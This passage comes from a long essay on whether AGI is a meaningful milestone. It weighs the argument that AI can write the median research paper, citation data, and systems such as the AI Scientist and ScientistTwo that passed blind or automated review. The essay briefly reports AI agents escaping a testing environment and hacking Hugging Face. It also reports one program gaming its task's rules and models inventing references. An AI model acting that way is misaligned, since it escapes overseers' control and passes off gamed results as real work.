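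Kamradt told Scientific American that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot. Under this definition, each ARC benchmark samples the remaining gap between people and AI, and replacing a saturated benchmark doesn't change the standard. Walsh applied the same idea to Astra when he said he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The definition's weakness is that someone who searches hard enough might always find an odd task on which people do better, and a single such task, even a harmless one, would postpone AGI for good. Whether a remaining gap matters depends on what it stops the system from doing.

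Milestones drawn from paid work shift even when no one cheats. Newman considered measuring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it could resolve. But once AI can handle a kind of request, people use it to clear those requests, leaving open only the ones it cannot resolve, so the measured share would always be close to zero. Freelance marketplaces and job descriptions change in the same way. A colleague, David Glazer, suggested counting the *closed* requests that AI had resolved without help. This avoids the problem but measures only the combined effect of all the tools in use, and only after a delay.

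Newman thought only two items on his own list met all four requirements: doing the laundry in a random house and acing the Putnam. The Putnam is an odd choice, since a timed exam on closed problems is a proxy by his own account and has little economic effect. DeepSeek's near-perfect score supports this, since it was an impressive result in mathematics that hardly anyone outside the field had reason to notice.

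### The case that AGI is not a milestone at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that a milestone is useful if something changes when a system passes it, and that no threshold of general capability suddenly changes AI's effects on the world. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt about what the scientists had achieved. When a company announces AGI, under any definition, it gives businesses and governments nothing definite to act on.

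Narayanan and Kapoor reach this conclusion by considering each kind of definition separately. If AGI means a large economic effect, nobody can recognise it at release, because the effect depends on firms building products, reorganising work and learning to trust the results, a process Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. If AGI means a set of capabilities, developers can test for it at release, but the test results do not predict its economic effect. They make a similar argument about danger, which depends on the power and access people give a system as well as on its abilities.

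Events in September 2026 gave the argument some support. Altman said that a declaration of AGI would have no significance, and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, set out to explain why the stock market did not react. But the argument is weaker on access, because a system can gain access that nobody meant to give it. In July, according to Information Age, AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. What mattered there was the specific ability to break into computers, which a laboratory can test for without deciding whether the system is AGI.

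The main point of dispute is whether AI will speed up its own development. If systems that can do nearly all AI research would improve themselves much faster than people could, that ability is a threshold worth watching for, and its effects might come before ordinary firms adopt the technology. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts described a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked 299 researchers how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Of these, 29% called it likely or quite likely, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

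## The argument that an ordinary research paper is within reach

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey expected producing a machine-learning paper to be among the tasks AI would take longest to achieve. A year earlier, Lao Mein (2022), in *Human-level Diplomacy was my fire alarm*, had argued that AI was already close to an easier goal, producing the median academic paper. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI, on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He writes under a pseudonym, works with genetic tests for cancer and describes AI as his hobby. Cicero, a Meta program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, had impressed him because it could turn data into a plan, discuss the plan in English and then revise it. He thought such systems might automate many complex tasks, including research, if they could stay coherent for longer.

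### The nine steps

To make this plausible, Lao Mein described how "the median academic paper actually gets written" and noted what AI could do at each step:

1. An academic feels pressure to publish and takes stock of contacts, resources and possible funding.
2. The academic looks for the paper with the most impact for the least effort, and analysing other people's data becomes very tempting. AI can probably search public data for useful sets that few people have used.
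3. The academic applies for funding. AI can do this part.
4. The academic tries out hypotheses and picks the one with the lowest *p*-value. Automated hypothesis discovery "can help greatly", and a language model can probably estimate how many citations each candidate would earn.
5. The hypothesis and data become a set of core ideas, then an abstract. He thought the models of 2022 could already do this.
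6. The academic writes the paper. A rough template, several attempts by a model and "a bit of human help" can probably produce a full-length paper without arousing suspicion.
7. A middling journal sends the paper back a few times and accepts it once the academic has added the recommended citations. He thought specialised models were already making edits of this kind.
8. The journal publishes the paper. "Remember that the median paper has 0 citations."
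9. AI analysis suggests follow-up experiments.

The list is partly satire. Lao Mein says that AI can write funding applications and abstracts, but claims only that it helps with the hypothesis. The first step is a motive and the eighth is an event, so neither needs automating. No step covers collecting data or running an experiment, so the list fits papers that use existing data.

Lao Mein doesn't set out a formal argument, but the post relies on four premises:

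1. The median paper follows a routine.
2. AI can do each step of the routine.
3. AI can do the steps one after another without a person rescuing the project.
4. A system that does all this has human-level ability at research.

The second premise is weakest at the fourth step, the choice of hypothesis. Lao Mein writes that a bad paper has a boring or flawed hypothesis and bad results, but that the same data and methods can produce a good paper if the hypothesis is more insightful. Most of a paper's value therefore depends on a step that he expected AI to assist with, not take over.

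The step he describes also has a statistical flaw. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Many fields call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05. Someone who tests 20 independent hypotheses, all of them false, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one "significant" result. Statisticians correct for the number of tests, but Lao Mein's academic does not. A program that tested 1,000 false hypotheses in the same way would find about 50 significant results, enough for many worthless papers. A program could also apply the correction every time, but it would then have fewer results to publish.

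### Median of what?

A *median paper* is one of middling quality within a stated group, such as all published papers or all submissions to one venue. Lao Mein doesn't say which group he means. His claim that the median paper has no citations is easy to check for a given group, because it requires at least half of the group's papers to be uncited.

The claim is false in most fields for journal articles more than a few years old. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, measured the share of articles in the Web of Science citation database that had no citations within ten years of publication, excluding self-citations. It was 34% for articles from 1980 and 11% for articles from 2010. Nicolaisen and Frandsen (2019), in *Zero Impact*, examined 29 million documents in another database, Scopus, and found that the uncited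 share depends heavily on a document's field, age and type. Times Higher Education found an even wider range between disciplines among Scopus publications from 2012.

| Papers | Uncited | Counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalysis, 2012 | 3% | After five years | Times Higher Education |
| Articles in all fields, 2010 | 11% | After ten years | Kozlowski and colleagues |
| Physics and astronomy articles, 1996–2015 | 11% | In 2018 | Nicolaisen and Frandsen |
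| Computer science articles, 1996–2015 | 16% | In 2018 | Nicolaisen and Frandsen |
| Computer science conference papers, 1996–2015 | 33% | In 2018 | Nicolaisen and Frandsen |
| Arts and humanities articles, 1996–2015 | 33% | In 2018 | Nicolaisen and Frandsen |
| Physics and astronomy conference papers, 1996–2015 | 51% | In 2018 | Nicolaisen and Frandsen |
| Visual and performing arts, 2012 | 77% | After five years | Times Higher Education |

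The share of papers that go uncited varies by venue as well as by field. *Citation analysis of computer systems papers* quotes an estimate that 44.8% of all computer science papers are uncited after five years, but the figure was 1.5% at the systems conferences it examined.

Lao Mein's claim is closer to the truth for very recent papers. According to *Open Access effect on uncitedness* (2020), on average 49% of a journal's papers are uncited two years after publication. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, found that about 87% of the conference's 2025 papers (128 of 147) had no citations as of May 2026, compared with about 12% of papers at least three years old.

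The median citation count can also be zero in a catalogue that includes everything. Prophy, a company that analyses scientists' citation networks, says that 56.7% of all articles in the open catalogue OpenAlex have no citations. But in its own database, after it removed supplementary materials and front matter, the share was 49.2%, just under half. These figures come from a company blog, which is weaker evidence than the published studies.

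The belief that most papers go uncited is much older than the post. Harzing (2025), in *Myth busted*, traces it largely to two short news items in *Science* in 1990 and 1991. The first reported that 55% of papers from 1981 to 1985 received no citations within five years. David Pendlebury, who had supplied the data, soon pointed out that the count included letters, meeting abstracts and obituaries, but the original number kept circulating. When Harzing repeated the count for about 4,000 management articles from 2020, she found that 3.3% were uncited about five years later.

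The claim also fits poorly with Lao Mein's seventh step, where the paper goes to a journal with an impact factor of 3. A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in one year. Because a few papers collect most of the citations, this average can be well above zero even when many articles have none. At the Brazilian conference, one paper with 1,008 citations raised the mean for 2020 to 17.9, while the median was 4. Still, a typical article in a journal with an impact factor of 3 will probably receive a few citations within several years. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) reports a median of 5 citations and a mean of 11.6 for 53,194 papers in that field.

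So the median journal article has a few citations in most fields. This correction doesn't weaken the argument much, because a few citations don't prove quality, and in step seven the academic adds some citations only to satisfy a journal. It matters more which group of papers the median is taken from. If a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, for example, it rejects the median one, so a machine that matched the median submission would be writing rejected papers. To match the median accepted paper, it would have to do better than most of the researchers who submitted.

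### A year of a trained student's work

A commenter called delton137 objected to the first premise, that the median paper follows a routine. In a reply to Lao Mein, he wrote that even a low-value paper generally takes a graduate student with specialised training about a year, assuming the equipment is already in place. He added that not all science is driven by data, because some starts from observation or theory.

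The year is weaker evidence than it looks, because students spend part of it learning the field and waiting for other people, and a machine may need to do neither. The time people need is also a poor guide to what is hard for machines. People need years of practice to play chess well, for example, but playing it well isn't hard for machines. Still, the year suggests that the nine-step list leaves out a lot of work. What Lao Mein calls "pulling threads" in step four may take months, in which the student discovers that a variable doesn't mean what its label suggests, that two data sets define a disease differently, or that the obvious analysis is impossible. The student has to decide how to handle each of these problems, and the list doesn't include those decisions.

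The objection about kinds of science is stronger. A paper that reports a new fossil or measurement requires someone to obtain it, and a theoretical paper may have no data to search. Lao Mein's routine is for secondary analysis, the study of data that somebody else collected. Such papers are common in medicine, where large public data sets exist, but he gives no estimate of their share of the literature. The first premise is therefore plausible for the median secondary analysis, but applying the argument to the median paper in general would require more evidence. In fields such as machine learning, where an experiment consists of running code, software can also do much of the work of producing new data, and developers have concentrated their attempts at automated research in those fields.

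### Nine steps in a row

Even if AI can do every step, it may not be able to do all of them in succession. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the paper, all nine steps succeed with probability *p*⁹. At 95% reliability per step this is 63%, and at 90% it is 39%. To finish 95% of its papers, a system would need to succeed at each step 99.4% of the time.

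Checking and retrying can greatly improve these numbers. If the system detects every failure and gets a second attempt at each step, a step with 90% reliability per attempt succeeds 99% of the time, because it fails only if both attempts fail. The whole chain then succeeds 91% of the time instead of 39%.

In practice the system will miss some failures. Let *c* be the share of failures that the check catches, and suppose that the check never rejects good work. If the system retries until its work passes, a step ends well with probability

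*s* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* = 0.9, a check that catches half of the failures, and unlimited retries, *s* is 94.7% and the chain succeeds 61% of the time. A single retry already gives 60%, and more retries can't fix the failures that the check misses. If the check catches 90% of failures instead, the chain succeeds 91% of the time. After the first retry or two, a better check helps far more than additional attempts.

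Some steps are easy to check. Code either runs or crashes, and a program can look up whether a cited paper exists. It is much harder to tell whether a hypothesis is interesting or whether a data set can answer the question, and the quality of the paper depends mostly on these judgments. Sometimes nobody knows whether they were right until the project is finished.

The result also depends on the assumption that steps fail independently. If failures cluster in the same projects, more papers succeed than the simple calculation suggests. With nine steps at 90% each, the chance that all succeed could be as high as 90% if the failures all hit the same papers, or as low as 10% if each hit a different paper. But clustering makes retries less useful, because a model may make the same error in interpreting the data the second time.

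Machines should be compared with people, who also fail at these steps. Lao Mein describes following an interesting idea, realising halfway through that it wouldn't work, and having to finish the paper anyway because it was too late to start over. A machine that could restart in an afternoon would not have this problem. If a system with 90% reliability per step wrote five papers, the chance that at least one was sound would be 91%, assuming the attempts were independent, though someone would still have to work out which were sound.

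Lao Mein's post leaves open whether the third premise holds. His forecast depends on systems staying coherent over longer periods, and his sixth step includes human help. That help is compatible with the premise if it only means correcting spelling. But a person who picks the best of several drafts is doing the checking, which, based on the calculation, seems to be one of the most valuable parts of the work.

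### What is a median paper worth?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known objection in a comment under Lao Mein's post. He wrote that the median academic paper contributes approximately nothing to scientific progress, so automating only such papers wouldn't speed it up much. He didn't find this reassuring overall, because he expected AI to accelerate the important research too, in industry and among some academics, and he expected each acceleration to lead to more.

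Lao Mein replied that the median paper is "a good hypothesis away" from making incremental progress, and that the top tenth of formulaic papers lead other scientists to explore further. As an example, he described his team's study of mutations in cancer-driving genes that accumulate in white blood cells with age without causing disease. These mutations were interfering with the team's cancer tests. The team wanted to know how much of the pattern came from mutated cells multiplying faster, and how much from some places in the DNA being more likely to mutate. Before starting a slow analysis of their own data, he found several twin studies. Identical twins were no more alike in these mutations than fraternal twins of the same sex, so he concluded that mutation-prone places in the DNA played no major role. He estimates that the papers, which were simple analyses of existing data, saved the team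 about a hundred hours of work.

The inference may be looser than it needed to be, since a hotspot that everybody shares would not make identical twins any more alike than fraternal ones, though he does say he is leaving out a lot of caveats. The example still shows how a dull paper can be useful. Other people can learn from a result of "no difference" what they can skip, though they may never cite it. Harzing likewise notes that some uncited articles matter because they show that a line of research isn't worth pursuing. She also cites research on biogeography (the study of where species live) that found authors don't cite most of the work that influenced them.

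But one example can't establish what the *median* paper is worth. Lao Mein remembered these papers because they were useful, and he doesn't say how many others he read that weren't. He says the benefit comes mainly from the top tenth of formulaic papers, which is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the median paper. The two disagree mostly about whether a system that can write middling papers will soon write better ones. Lao Mein thinks it will, because AI systems tend to go "from very subhuman to superhuman performance very fast".

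Kokotajlo's objection concerns the speed of science and leaves open whether a machine that writes median papers has the ability of a median scientist. The fourth premise, that it does, conflicts to some extent with the first. The more routine the median paper is, the easier it is to automate, but the less ability a machine demonstrates by writing one. If an academic can get a paper accepted by fishing for a low *p*-value and adding the journal's preferred citations, a machine can too, and neither has shown much ability to find things out. In Newman's terms, this would be a degenerate solution. If the median paper does require judgment, writing one would be a substantial achievement for a machine, but the nine-step list would no longer be good evidence that such a machine is close.

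As with the bar exam, a machine may also produce the paper without the other skills that people who can do so usually have. Lao Mein partly avoids this problem with an unusual definition of AGI, which he gave in the comments as roughly "an AI that can do my job". He imagines a patchwork of systems that separately automate everything he does. Producing the median paper is then part of the goal, so it doesn't have to indicate anything further. But this definition only supports a claim about his job, and other scientists have different jobs.

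### Can volume make up for quality?

Another answer to Kokotajlo is that mediocre papers could matter if there were enough of them. Lao Mein writes that in research "quantity is quality", because a scientist can throw away the bad ideas and keep the good ones. If a mediocre but correct paper cost $50 of computing instead of $10,000 of a graduate student's salary, the same budget would buy 200 times as many papers. If some of them improved AI itself, the next models would write better papers, and the process could reinforce itself without any system ever exceeding an average scientist.

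The figure of 200 leaves out the cost of finding the good papers. If a paper costs *m* to produce and *e* to evaluate, and a share *g* of papers is worth keeping, each good paper costs (*m* + *e*)/*g*. If evaluation takes $200 of an expert's time, the machine cuts the cost of a good paper by a factor of about 41 when its papers are good as often as the student's, and by a factor of 4 when they are good a tenth as often. If evaluation means repeating an experiment for $5,000, the factor falls to 3 in the first case, and in the second a good paper from the machine costs more than three times as much as one from the student.

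Mistakes in evaluation make this worse. Suppose that one paper in a hundred is good, and that referees recognise nine out of ten good papers but also let through one bad paper in ten. Only about 8% of the papers that pass will be good, and other scientists will have to deal with the rest. Producing more papers therefore helps most where checking is easy and reliable. A mathematical proof that software can verify is the best case, and a claim about the causes of a disease is close to the worst. AI can also make evaluation easier. Lao Mein expected to use it soon to find useful papers in the literature, which would make even a large volume of mediocre work easier to search.

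So far, writing seems to have sped up more than checking. *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes research that found scientists publish faster with language models. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched four large collections of papers for references to works that don't exist, a typical error of language models. If the trends it observed continued to the end of the year, those collections would contain about 147,000 such references from 2025 alone. Most of the affected papers had a few among many real ones, which points to widespread careless use of AI rather than a small number of fraudulent papers. An invented reference is one of the easiest faults in a paper to detect. Authors who miss these are unlikely to catch subtler errors, which somebody has to remove for the volume argument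 to hold.

### How much of a paper does AI write?

One of the predictions in Lao Mein's post was that by 2025, AI would write at least half the words in one of his published papers. He gave this an 80% chance, provided he kept working in a field close to academia. Only he can say whether it came true, but recent measurements show how common such papers had become.

The highest estimates come from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*. They counted 379 words, among them "delves" and "potential", that became more common in scientific papers after ChatGPT appeared. For any such word, let *q* be the share of papers that now contain it, and *p*ₕ the share that the trend of 2018–2022 would have led one to expect without language models. If a share *β* of papers had a model's help, and a share *p*ₘ of those contain the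 word, then

*q* = (1 − *β*)*p*ₕ + *βp*ₘ

Nobody can observe *p*ₘ directly, but it can't exceed 1, so *β* must be at least (*q* − *p*ₕ)/(1 − *p*ₕ). In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%, so authors used a model for at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues then checked whether abstracts contained any word from a much larger set. Nearly every paper that had a model's help contains at least one, so *p*ₘ is close to 1 and the minimum for *β* is close to the true share.

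By this method, 89% of open-access biomedical papers from December 2025 showed signs of a language model's help. The figure counts a paper even if a model only polished its discussion section, so it doesn't show whether AI wrote half the words. A more useful figure is that 40% of random 255-word passages showed signs of a model's help. If those passages all came from the 89% of papers, models had written or edited roughly 45% of the text in such papers. That is close to Lao Mein's threshold, but it includes light editing of sentences that a person wrote. The method also assumes that people's own vocabulary kept to its earlier trend, although some people may have begun to imitate the style of language models and others to avoid it.

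Detectors of AI-written text give much lower numbers. Richard She, in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (2026), ran the detector Pangram on papers from 13 major journals, leaving out their methods sections. It flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. Among papers from 2025, 12.4% contained at least one passage it classed as AI-written, but only 6 of 5,077 appeared to be entirely AI-written, and none of the six disclosed it. Such detectors can miss text that an author has reworked, and papers often appear a year or more after their authors write them, so the study probably understates how much authors were using AI to write in 2025. Even so, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was writing half of the typical paper.

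The prediction came too early as a forecast about biomedical scientists in general. It was more reasonable as a forecast about one person, who needed only one such paper in about three years. Practice also differs widely between countries. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 82% of papers from China in 2025 had some help from a language model, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom. The share of AI text is still growing. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a detector for mathematical writing that flagged 17.6% of the proofs sampled from recent papers by August 2026, using a threshold strict enough to flag almost none from before ChatGPT.

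Lao Mein had also expected a wave of low-impact papers, especially from China, "with even worse English than normal". He seems to have been wrong about the English. Before 2023, the marker words were much less common in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 they were about equally common in both, which suggests that many authors were using language models to improve their English.

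All these measurements concern the wording of papers, so they mainly cover the sixth of the nine steps and can't show how much of the research was automated. An author who found the hypothesis and ran the analysis could still pass Lao Mein's 50% mark by asking a model to write up the results. A detector might also find nothing in a paper whose idea and analysis came from a machine, if a scientist had rewritten every sentence. Testing the whole argument requires a system that does the research as well as the writing, such as the AI Scientist, which takes a machine-learning project from the idea to the finished manuscript.

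## AI-written papers under blind and automated review

The research company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist with academics at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in March, describes the system, which works only on machine learning. A person gives it a subfield or a broad theme, and it produces a paper and a review of that paper in four phases.

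### From theme to manuscript

In the first phase, a language model proposes research ideas and explains why each would be interesting and how to test it. The system searches a database of published papers and discards any idea that looks too much like existing work.

In the second phase, the system runs experiments. An early version started from code that a person supplied and ran up to five experiments in order. The later version writes its own code and explores possible experiments by *tree search*. Each node of the tree is one attempt at an experiment, in which a model writes a plan and a program, runs the program and plots the results. If the program crashes, or a model that can read images finds the plots misleading, the system marks the attempt as buggy. It then extends several nodes at once, sometimes trying to repair a buggy attempt and otherwise trying to improve the working attempt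 that a model rates as most promising.

The search has four stages. The system gets a basic version working, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and finally runs *ablation* studies, which change or remove parts of a method to find out which ones matter. After each stage, a model chooses the best attempt as the starting point for the next. The tree search therefore automates checking and retrying on a large scale. It detects crashes reliably, but it relies on another model's opinion to decide which attempts are promising.

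In the third phase, the system fills in a conference template from its notes and plots, and searches the literature for works to cite in up to 20 rounds. The fourth phase is the Automated Reviewer, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini model. It writes five separate reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and combines them into a decision to accept or reject the paper. The process takes between a few hours and a little over 15 hours. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the project's leaders, put the cost at about $140 a paper.

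### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are side meetings that take more preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. It accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they assessed came from an AI, but not which ones.

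Nobody edited the three manuscripts, but people gave the system the workshop's theme, filtered its outputs at each stage and chose which papers to submit. Lu and colleagues say they looked for ideas that fitted the theme, code that correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) says the team submitted what it thought were the top three papers, considering quality and diversity. Lu and colleagues argue that the filtering only saved money, since without it the system would have produced the same papers along with others. That is a fair point about who wrote the papers, but somebody with expertise still had to find them among the others, and the chosen papers probably have a higher success rate than the system's whole output.

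One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The paper reported a failed attempt to make neural networks better at combining things they have learned. The other two papers scored below the threshold.

The team withdrew the papers after the review, as planned from the start, so the organisers never made a final decision. The organisers told the team that they would very probably have accepted the paper, though Sakana AI acknowledges that they could still have rejected it. The team also reviewed all three papers itself and judged that none met the main conference's standards. Among other faults, the system had credited a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to the wrong author. Clune told Scientific American that the papers were "okay but not great".

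### What one success in three shows

The top 45% of 43 papers means about 19th place, which is above the median submission. At a 70% acceptance rate, however, the workshop would have accepted about 30 papers, and 19th place is below the median of those. The paper was also the best of three AI papers, and three submissions drawn at random would include at least one from the top half 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). The other two AI papers would have been among the 13 or so that the workshop rejected.

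The test shows that a system can sometimes take a project from a theme to a manuscript that reviewers find acceptable, even when they have been warned to expect papers from an AI. This gives some support to the third premise of Lao Mein's argument, that AI can do the steps one after another. The support is limited because people did part of the checking by discarding weak outputs between the stages.

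Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%. In fact, good luck would hardly come into it. If each of three human papers has a 70% chance, the probability that the workshop accepts one or none is

0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.216

or about 22%. One success in three is therefore no proof that the system writes worse papers than the people who submitted to the workshop. It is also compatible with a much worse system. If only 20% of a system's papers were good enough, it would get exactly one out of three accepted 38% of the time, compared with 19% for authors with a 70% chance. The result favours the lower rate by about two to one, which is weak evidence. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 1% to 91%.

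The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of the system. If each paper has a 20% chance of passing, ten submissions will produce at least one acceptance 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so a company that announced only its successes would usually have something to announce. The AI Scientist's team avoided this by agreeing on three submissions in advance and reporting all of them. Selecting which drafts to submit can have a similar effect, though, if the person choosing can recognise a good one.

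### How reliable is peer review?

Reviewers often disagree, so even a fair test with a single set of reviewers is noisy. NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers independently. In the 2021 experiment, which covered roughly a tenth of submissions, the committees agreed on 73% of papers, but most of those were rejections. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 52%. Lu and colleagues use the 2021 results as their benchmark for human reviewers.

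argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blog post about the 2026 conference season, describes the papers that a large machine-learning conference accepts as a random subset of its submissions. The NeurIPS figures show that this is an exaggeration. If the choice were random, one committee's decision would be no guide to the other's. In fact, a paper that the first committee accepted had a 48% chance with the second, and a paper that it rejected had a 17% chance. Acceptance is real evidence of quality, but a single acceptance is not much of it.

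Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer with conference decisions in the same way. They report its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of accepted papers that it also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Random guessing gives about 50%. The Automated Reviewer scored 66% on ICLR papers from 2025, which postdate the model's training data. The human committees at NeurIPS also scored 66%, but they made the opposite mistakes.

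| Reviewer | Accepts, of papers that the conference accepted | Accepts, of papers that the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |

The human committee missed many papers that the other committee liked, while the Automated Reviewer approved about half of the papers that the conference had rejected. Suppose the Automated Reviewer judged 100 submissions to a conference that accepts 32. It would approve about 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68, so the conference would have accepted only 43% of the papers the Automated Reviewer approved. With the human committee's error rates, the figure would be 57%. Lu and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

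The Automated Reviewer is also used to track progress, and it scores the AI Scientist's papers higher when the system runs on newer models or has more computing power. The reviewer's leniency matters less here, because a reviewer that is equally lenient with every system can still rank them correctly. The trend would be misleading only if newer models had become better at getting high scores from an AI reviewer without doing better research.

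### Acceptance at a main conference

According to Scientific American, another AI company, Intology, said that a paper by its system Zochi had passed peer review for the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. People verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. This help could have affected the outcome, since verification removes errors that might lead to rejection, and a good answer to an objection can change a reviewer's mind. Zochi's result is therefore weaker evidence than the AI Scientist's of what a machine can do alone, although its paper passed a harder test.

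The Autoscience Institute says that ICLR workshops accepted its system's papers even earlier. Sakana AI describes what is probably the same work as partly human, saying that people wrote the section on related research, polished the language and corrected the citations. The reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the papers were accepted in a track that was for very short papers and aimed to be inclusive.

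The number of later acceptances would be a poor measure of progress, because conferences have changed their rules. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, and that conferences and journals usually cannot detect them reliably. Authors who submit one anyway have every reason to hide it. A proper test needs the organisers' consent, as the workshop experiment had.

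Journals have more evidence about papers that people wrote with AI's help. The editors of *Organization Science*, a management journal, ran the AI detector Pangram on 6,957 submissions from a five-year period. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT's release while the quality of writing had fallen. Manuscripts with very little AI text were the most likely to be published, in that journal or any other. Authors with weaker material may use AI more, so this doesn't prove that AI made the other manuscripts worse.

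### ScientistTwo

Google's ScientistTwo, which appeared in September 2026, has the most impressive results of any of these systems, but AI reviewers made most of the judgments. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (*ScientistTwo*, 2026) gave it 107 research problems from papers accepted at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). For each problem, the system had to find a method that outperformed the published one and write a paper about it.

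ScientistTwo starts by listing the limitations of the published method and generating ideas to overcome them. It tests the most novel ideas on part of the data, discards the failures and tries the rest on all the data. It then develops new ideas from what worked and what didn't. Once it has drafted a paper, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system runs more experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper. A final agent can send the project back for further work on the idea.

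The system improved on the published method in 86 of the 107 cases, or 80%. The average improvement was 25%, but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. A paper took about two and a half days to produce and cost about $3,800, compared with $140 for the AI Scientist.

ScholarPeer accepted 92% of ScientistTwo's 86 papers, but ScientistTwo had revised them to satisfy ScholarPeer. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's results are more informative because it had no part in the revisions. It accepted 72% of the papers, or 58% if the 21 problems without a successful paper count as failures. It accepted 88% of the 107 human papers that the problems came from. This is a demanding comparison, because conference reviewers had already selected the human papers, and ICML had singled out 64 of them as "spotlight" papers. On problems from ordinary NeurIPS papers, the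 acceptance rate was about 76% for both ScientistTwo's papers and the human ones.

For the ICML problems, the first round of revision raised the acceptance rate from 47% to 80% with one AI reviewer, ScholarPeer, and from 49% to 73% with the other, the Stanford reviewer. The second round raised ScholarPeer's rate to 94%, but the Stanford reviewer's fell to 69%. That drop is only two papers, so the second round may have done no harm, but it apparently improved the papers only by the standards of ScholarPeer, which had asked for the changes.

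Both AI reviewers rejected every earlier paper they reviewed from Zochi and the AI Scientist. The Stanford reviewer gave the AI Scientist's three papers an average of 2.5 out of 10, although human reviewers at the workshop had given one of them 6.33. The AI reviewers applied a main-conference standard, which explains at least some of the gap. The low scores make it unlikely that the Stanford reviewer accepts anything that looks like a paper.

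Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced human reviewers to compare 33 of the system's papers with accepted human papers. The reviewers rated them equal overall, slightly preferring the human papers for their methods and the system's for the breadth of their experiments. This is better evidence than the AI reviews, but it leaves out the problems on which the system failed, and the reviewers were telling the system's developers which papers they preferred, not deciding what a conference should publish.

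The system's internal checks also mattered. In an earlier configuration without them, 11 of 50 papers described a method that didn't match the code, one program got its result by breaking the rules of the task, and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. The checks caught all these faults, including some that a reviewer who sees only the paper could easily miss.

Improving on a published method is ordinary work in machine learning, and many papers do nothing else. But ScientistTwo started with a problem that human researchers had already identified as worth solving, along with a known best result, working code and a score for judging whether a new method was better.

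### Agents that choose their own questions

Ko Fujimura of Otsuma Women's University in Japan removed most of that help in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). People chose only a broad area, societal problems that can be studied with open data. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had to think of at least 12 questions, reject those with obvious flaws, choose one, do the research on a laptop and write the paper. A second model criticised its five best questions, and a third reran the finished study and reviewed the draft. Fujimura reports all five runs rather than only the best ones, although he decided to count the first, a pilot, after seeing three of the others.

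All five runs produced a complete paper without research advice from people. Their questions were sensible but narrow, such as whether satellite data can detect a year's change in tree cover, or how best to choose training examples so that small wetlands show up on a map. Although no run could see the others, four of the five used the same new type of satellite data. The instructions required a recent technology, public data and a way to check the answers, and few resources met all of those conditions.

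Two further AI models judged the final papers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop. Muse Wonder was stricter, answering "yes" in three of its ten reviews and "borderline" in the other seven. It rated none good enough for the main track of a leading venue, and Gemini rated only a few borderline. The reviews were not blind to the papers' AI authorship, and Fujimura had not calibrated them against human decisions. Still, both models judged the papers mostly correct but not very novel. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they described the study's main answer as partly predictable from its design.

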